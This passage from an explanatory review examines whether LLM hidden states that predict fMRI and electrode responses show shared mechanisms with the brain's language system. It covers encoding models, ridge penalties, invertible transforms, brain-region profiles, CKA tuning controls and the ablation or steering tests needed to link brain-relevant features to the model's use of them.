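Schrimpf and colleagues took a link like the one in the first row as evidence that the brain's language system is optimized for prediction. By the same reasoning, the last row would be evidence that the listeners' brains were translating the stories into German, although none of the listeners spoke German fluently. Antonello and Huth think it more likely that some feature sets contain many kinds of information about language, which help in predicting the next word, translating into German and predicting brain responses.

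They attribute the mistake to reversing an inference. If the brain encodes a feature, a model that also encodes it should fit the brain better, other things being equal. It doesn't follow that the brain encodes every feature that the best-fitting model encodes.

They acknowledge that their own explanation isn't proven either. The first two correlations don't differ significantly, so the data can't show that general usefulness matters more than prediction. The 97 sets also come from only about 14 sources, and many are layers of the same model, so the correlations rest on far fewer than 97 independent comparisons.

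A comparison of layers also supports Antonello and Huth's argument. In GPT-2 Small, the last of the 12 layers is best at predicting the next word, but the ninth is best at predicting brain activity. They fitted a regression on both layers together and found that the last explained no significant variance beyond the ninth anywhere in the cortex. We would expect it to do so in any brain area that represented predictions of the next word. However, fMRI may be too coarse to detect this, and in the podcast recordings, late layers predicted some electrode activity that the best layer missed.

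Nastase and colleagues also rely on the finding that a word's hidden state helps predict brain activity before the word begins. This effect persisted after researchers controlled for the preceding words. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, replies that the statistical structure of language could produce the same effect. Suppose activity in some area still reflects "ran" when a listener is about to hear "door". Because the two words tend to occur together, features of "door" will help predict that activity even if the brain has predicted nothing. Nastase and colleagues describe the question as still under debate.

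Both explanations allow that LLMs contain features relevant to the brain. If a feature helps with many language tasks, an LLM probably uses it, though not necessarily in the combination of units that predicts a voxel.

### Prediction accuracy as a constraint on theories

Zhang and colleagues are more cautious. They treat accurate predictions as evidence that LLMs capture dimensions relevant to human language processing, but want behavioural, temporal, causal and biological evidence before anyone claims a shared mechanism. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers comparing models with people test a model against simpler baselines and altered versions of itself, then check whether disrupting particular components changes the result as the theory predicts.

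*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that the brain's mechanisms for language are much less well understood than those for vision. Even with a complete account of how an LLM works, researchers would have little in the brain to compare it to.

An accurate prediction can rule theories out. In Tuckute and colleagues' data, hidden states predicted the language network's responses much better than surprisal did, so a theory in which the network tracks only surprisal must be incomplete. But the prediction can't distinguish among the infinitely many mechanisms that would make the same information available.

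### Different hidden states with identical predictions

Suppose one LLM has hidden states h, and an encoding model with weights w predicts a voxel from them. A second LLM has hidden states

h′ = Ah

where A is any table of numbers that can be inverted, meaning that h can be recovered exactly from h′. Now give the second LLM the weights w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw. Its prediction is

w′ · h′ = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = w · h

The two encoding models make identical predictions for every possible sentence, so no amount of brain data can distinguish them. A closed-loop experiment can't either, because it would select the same sentences using either model.

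For example, suppose the first LLM has one unit for surprise (1 for a surprising sentence, −1 for a predictable one) and another for how easy the sentence is to picture (1 for easy, −1 for hard). In the second LLM, the first unit is the sum of these two values and the second is a tenth of the picture value:

h′ = (h₁ + h₂, 0.1h₂)

A voxel responds only to surprise, so w = (1, 0). The formula gives w′ = (1, −10). All the numbers are invented.

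| Sentence | h | h′ | Measured response | w · h | w′ · h′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The octopus ironed my father's trousers." | (1, 1) | (2, 0.1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Tuesday's logic outlived its own permission." | (1, −1) | (0, −0.1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "The children ran to the door." | (−1, 1) | (0, 0.1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| "It depends on what you mean." | (−1, −1) | (−2, −0.1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The first LLM has a unit for surprise and the second doesn't, but the predictions are the same. Real LLMs can differ even more than this. When researchers predict a single response, only w · h has to match between the two LLMs, and everything else in their hidden states can differ.

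### What ridge penalties and nonlinear differences change

In practice, researchers use ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, and the second LLM's encoding model needs a weight of −10 to undo the mixing. With the penalty set to α = 1, the encoding models no longer make the same predictions.

| Sentence | Measured response | Ridge prediction from h | Ridge prediction from h′ |
|---|---|---|---|
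| Octopus | 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Tuesday's logic | 1 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Children | −1 | −0.80 | −0.02 |
| "It depends" | −1 | −0.80 | −0.89 |

The correlation with the measured responses is 1 for the first LLM and 0.72 for the second, although both contain the same information. Lowering the penalty α to 0.01 would raise the second correlation to 0.98, but noisy recordings often require a larger penalty. So when one LLM predicts the brain better than another, both may have the relevant feature, but the better predictor may have it in a larger or less mixed form.

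The penalty doesn't distinguish all such pairs of LLMs. If A only rotates the hidden states, w′ is as long as w, so the penalty and the ridge predictions stay the same. A rotation can turn a code with one property per unit into one where every unit mixes every property. Encoding models fit both codes equally well, so a good fit is not good evidence that a code is distributed. Recordings from single neurons and studies of single LLM units provide better evidence for Nastase and colleagues' claim about format.

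Nonlinear differences are easier to detect. Suppose a third LLM stores the product h₁h₂ in one unit and h₂ in the other. For the four sentences in the table, its hidden states are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Multiplying the two units recovers the surprise value for every sentence, so no information is missing. But neither unit correlates with surprise, so a linear regression can only predict zero.

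Antonello and Huth restricted their comparisons to linear mappings for this reason, so that two feature sets would count as different if only a nonlinear mapping could connect them. If a linear encoding model works, the information must therefore be available as a weighted sum of units, but the information may still be present if the model fails.

### Relations between brain regions

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling et al., 2026) proposes a stricter standard, so far only for vision. It uses fMRI recordings of people watching videos to compare a wide range of vision models. Very different models looked equivalent by the usual scores, which match one layer with one brain region at a time. The researchers then measured how each region's activity relates to that of all the other regions. They argue that a model that matches a region should also reproduce these relationships.

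To illustrate the difference, suppose two LLMs match a temporal language area equally well. The table gives invented results for how the same hidden states relate to other areas.

| Area | Similarity to the temporal area in the brain | Match with LLM X | Match with LLM Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal language area | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Frontal language area | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Auditory cortex | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
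| Place area | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Ranking the other brain areas by how well they match LLM X gives the same order as ranking them by how well they match the temporal area. LLM Y matches the auditory cortex almost as well as it matches the temporal area, its supposed target, so it may be predicting the temporal area from something related to sound.

In the vision data, the profiles were very similar from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them. Models that had nearly tied for a given region differed on this test. Höfling et al. conclude that the usual scores may be good enough for choosing a model to predict brain responses, but that claims that a model's computations are similar to the brain's may need a stronger test such as this one.

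The standard would need to be adjusted somewhat for language. Jia's second test applied a similar idea to LLMs, but in one dataset even another listener's brain activity failed it. The five core language areas respond so similarly that their profiles would barely differ. Researchers would have to include areas outside the language network, or use the difference Lepori, Kay and Tuckute found in how well surprisal predicts activity in the frontal and temporal areas.

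This standard doesn't remove the algebraic problem either. If researchers measure each match with an unpenalized regression, h and Ah give the same predictions for every region, and so the same profile. Scores based on distances between hidden states, such as those in representational similarity analysis, can distinguish the two. For example, "Tuesday's logic" and the children running to the door are 2.8 apart in the first LLM, farther than most of the other pairs, but only 0.2 apart in the second.

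Distance-based scores can also mislead, because training can raise them even with the wrong brain data. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained three Pythia models to bring the geometry of their hidden states closer to fMRI responses to 627 sentences. It measured the match with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of similarities between sentences. The score rose from 0.095 without this training to 0.337 with it, against a noise ceiling of about 0.54. But it still reached 0.31 when the researchers assigned the fMRI responses to the wrong sentences, and also when they trained the models toward random noise.

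Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the training procedure, not the brain data. This result shows why Merlin and Toneva's brain-tuning comparison needed a version trained the same way on shuffled recordings. The test used models deliberately trained toward a target, so it doesn't show that an ordinary LLM's scores are meaningless.

### From driving the brain to use by the model

Even a perfect match between hidden states and brain activity would leave open what the LLM does with the information. Suppose two LLMs have identical hidden states, but the later layers of one read only the surprise unit and those of the other read only the picture unit. Every brain score, linear or not, would be the same for both. To get from "this feature drives the brain" to "the LLM uses this feature", we need all of these premises:

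1. Text with more of some property raises the response of a brain area. Researchers test this by driving the brain.
2. The property itself raises the response, and not something that usually comes with it. Driving the brain tests this too, if the texts vary the property and hold its usual companions constant.
3. Researchers can read the property out of the LLM's hidden states, including for kinds of text that they didn't use to fit the readout. This is a test of decoding.
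4. The readout follows the property itself, not a collection of cues that tend to occur with it. Decoding can test this with the same controlled texts as premise 2.
5. The LLM's output depends on that information. Researchers test this by ablation, or by changing the hidden states in some other way that leaves the rest of the information intact.

The first two premises concern only the brain, so a closed-loop experiment can confirm both without showing anything about what the model uses. Generative causal testing supports the first premise for food preparation, since stories about it raised the response of the voxel they targeted. Lepori and colleagues found that two of their common predictors tracked token count only after averaging over the sentence, which shows why the fourth premise needs its own test.

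Ablation studies have come closest to testing the fifth premise, but they have not tested it for a single named property that also drove the brain in a closed-loop experiment. Merlin and Toneva found that removing brain-predictive information hurt performance on language tasks but did not measurably hurt word prediction. Cui and colleagues tested the reverse dependence and found that damaged LLMs predict brain activity less well.

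Testing the fifth premise also requires shifting the hidden states in the right direction. The researchers shifted LLaMA-3's hidden states along the encoding model's weights, but such a shift can change other properties too. In the second LLM of the example, those weights are (1, −10). A shift in that direction that raises surprise by 1 also lowers the picture value by 0.99, so any effect on the output could come from either property. Raising surprise alone requires a shift along (1, 0). This mismatch between the weights that read out a property and the direction that changes it alone may be one reason why steering LLaMA-3 worked for one participant's encoding models and not for another's.

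Researchers could find a better direction by comparing hidden states for pairs of texts that differ only in the property of interest. Shifting a hidden state along that direction should then change the LLM's next-word probabilities in the same way that changing the text does.
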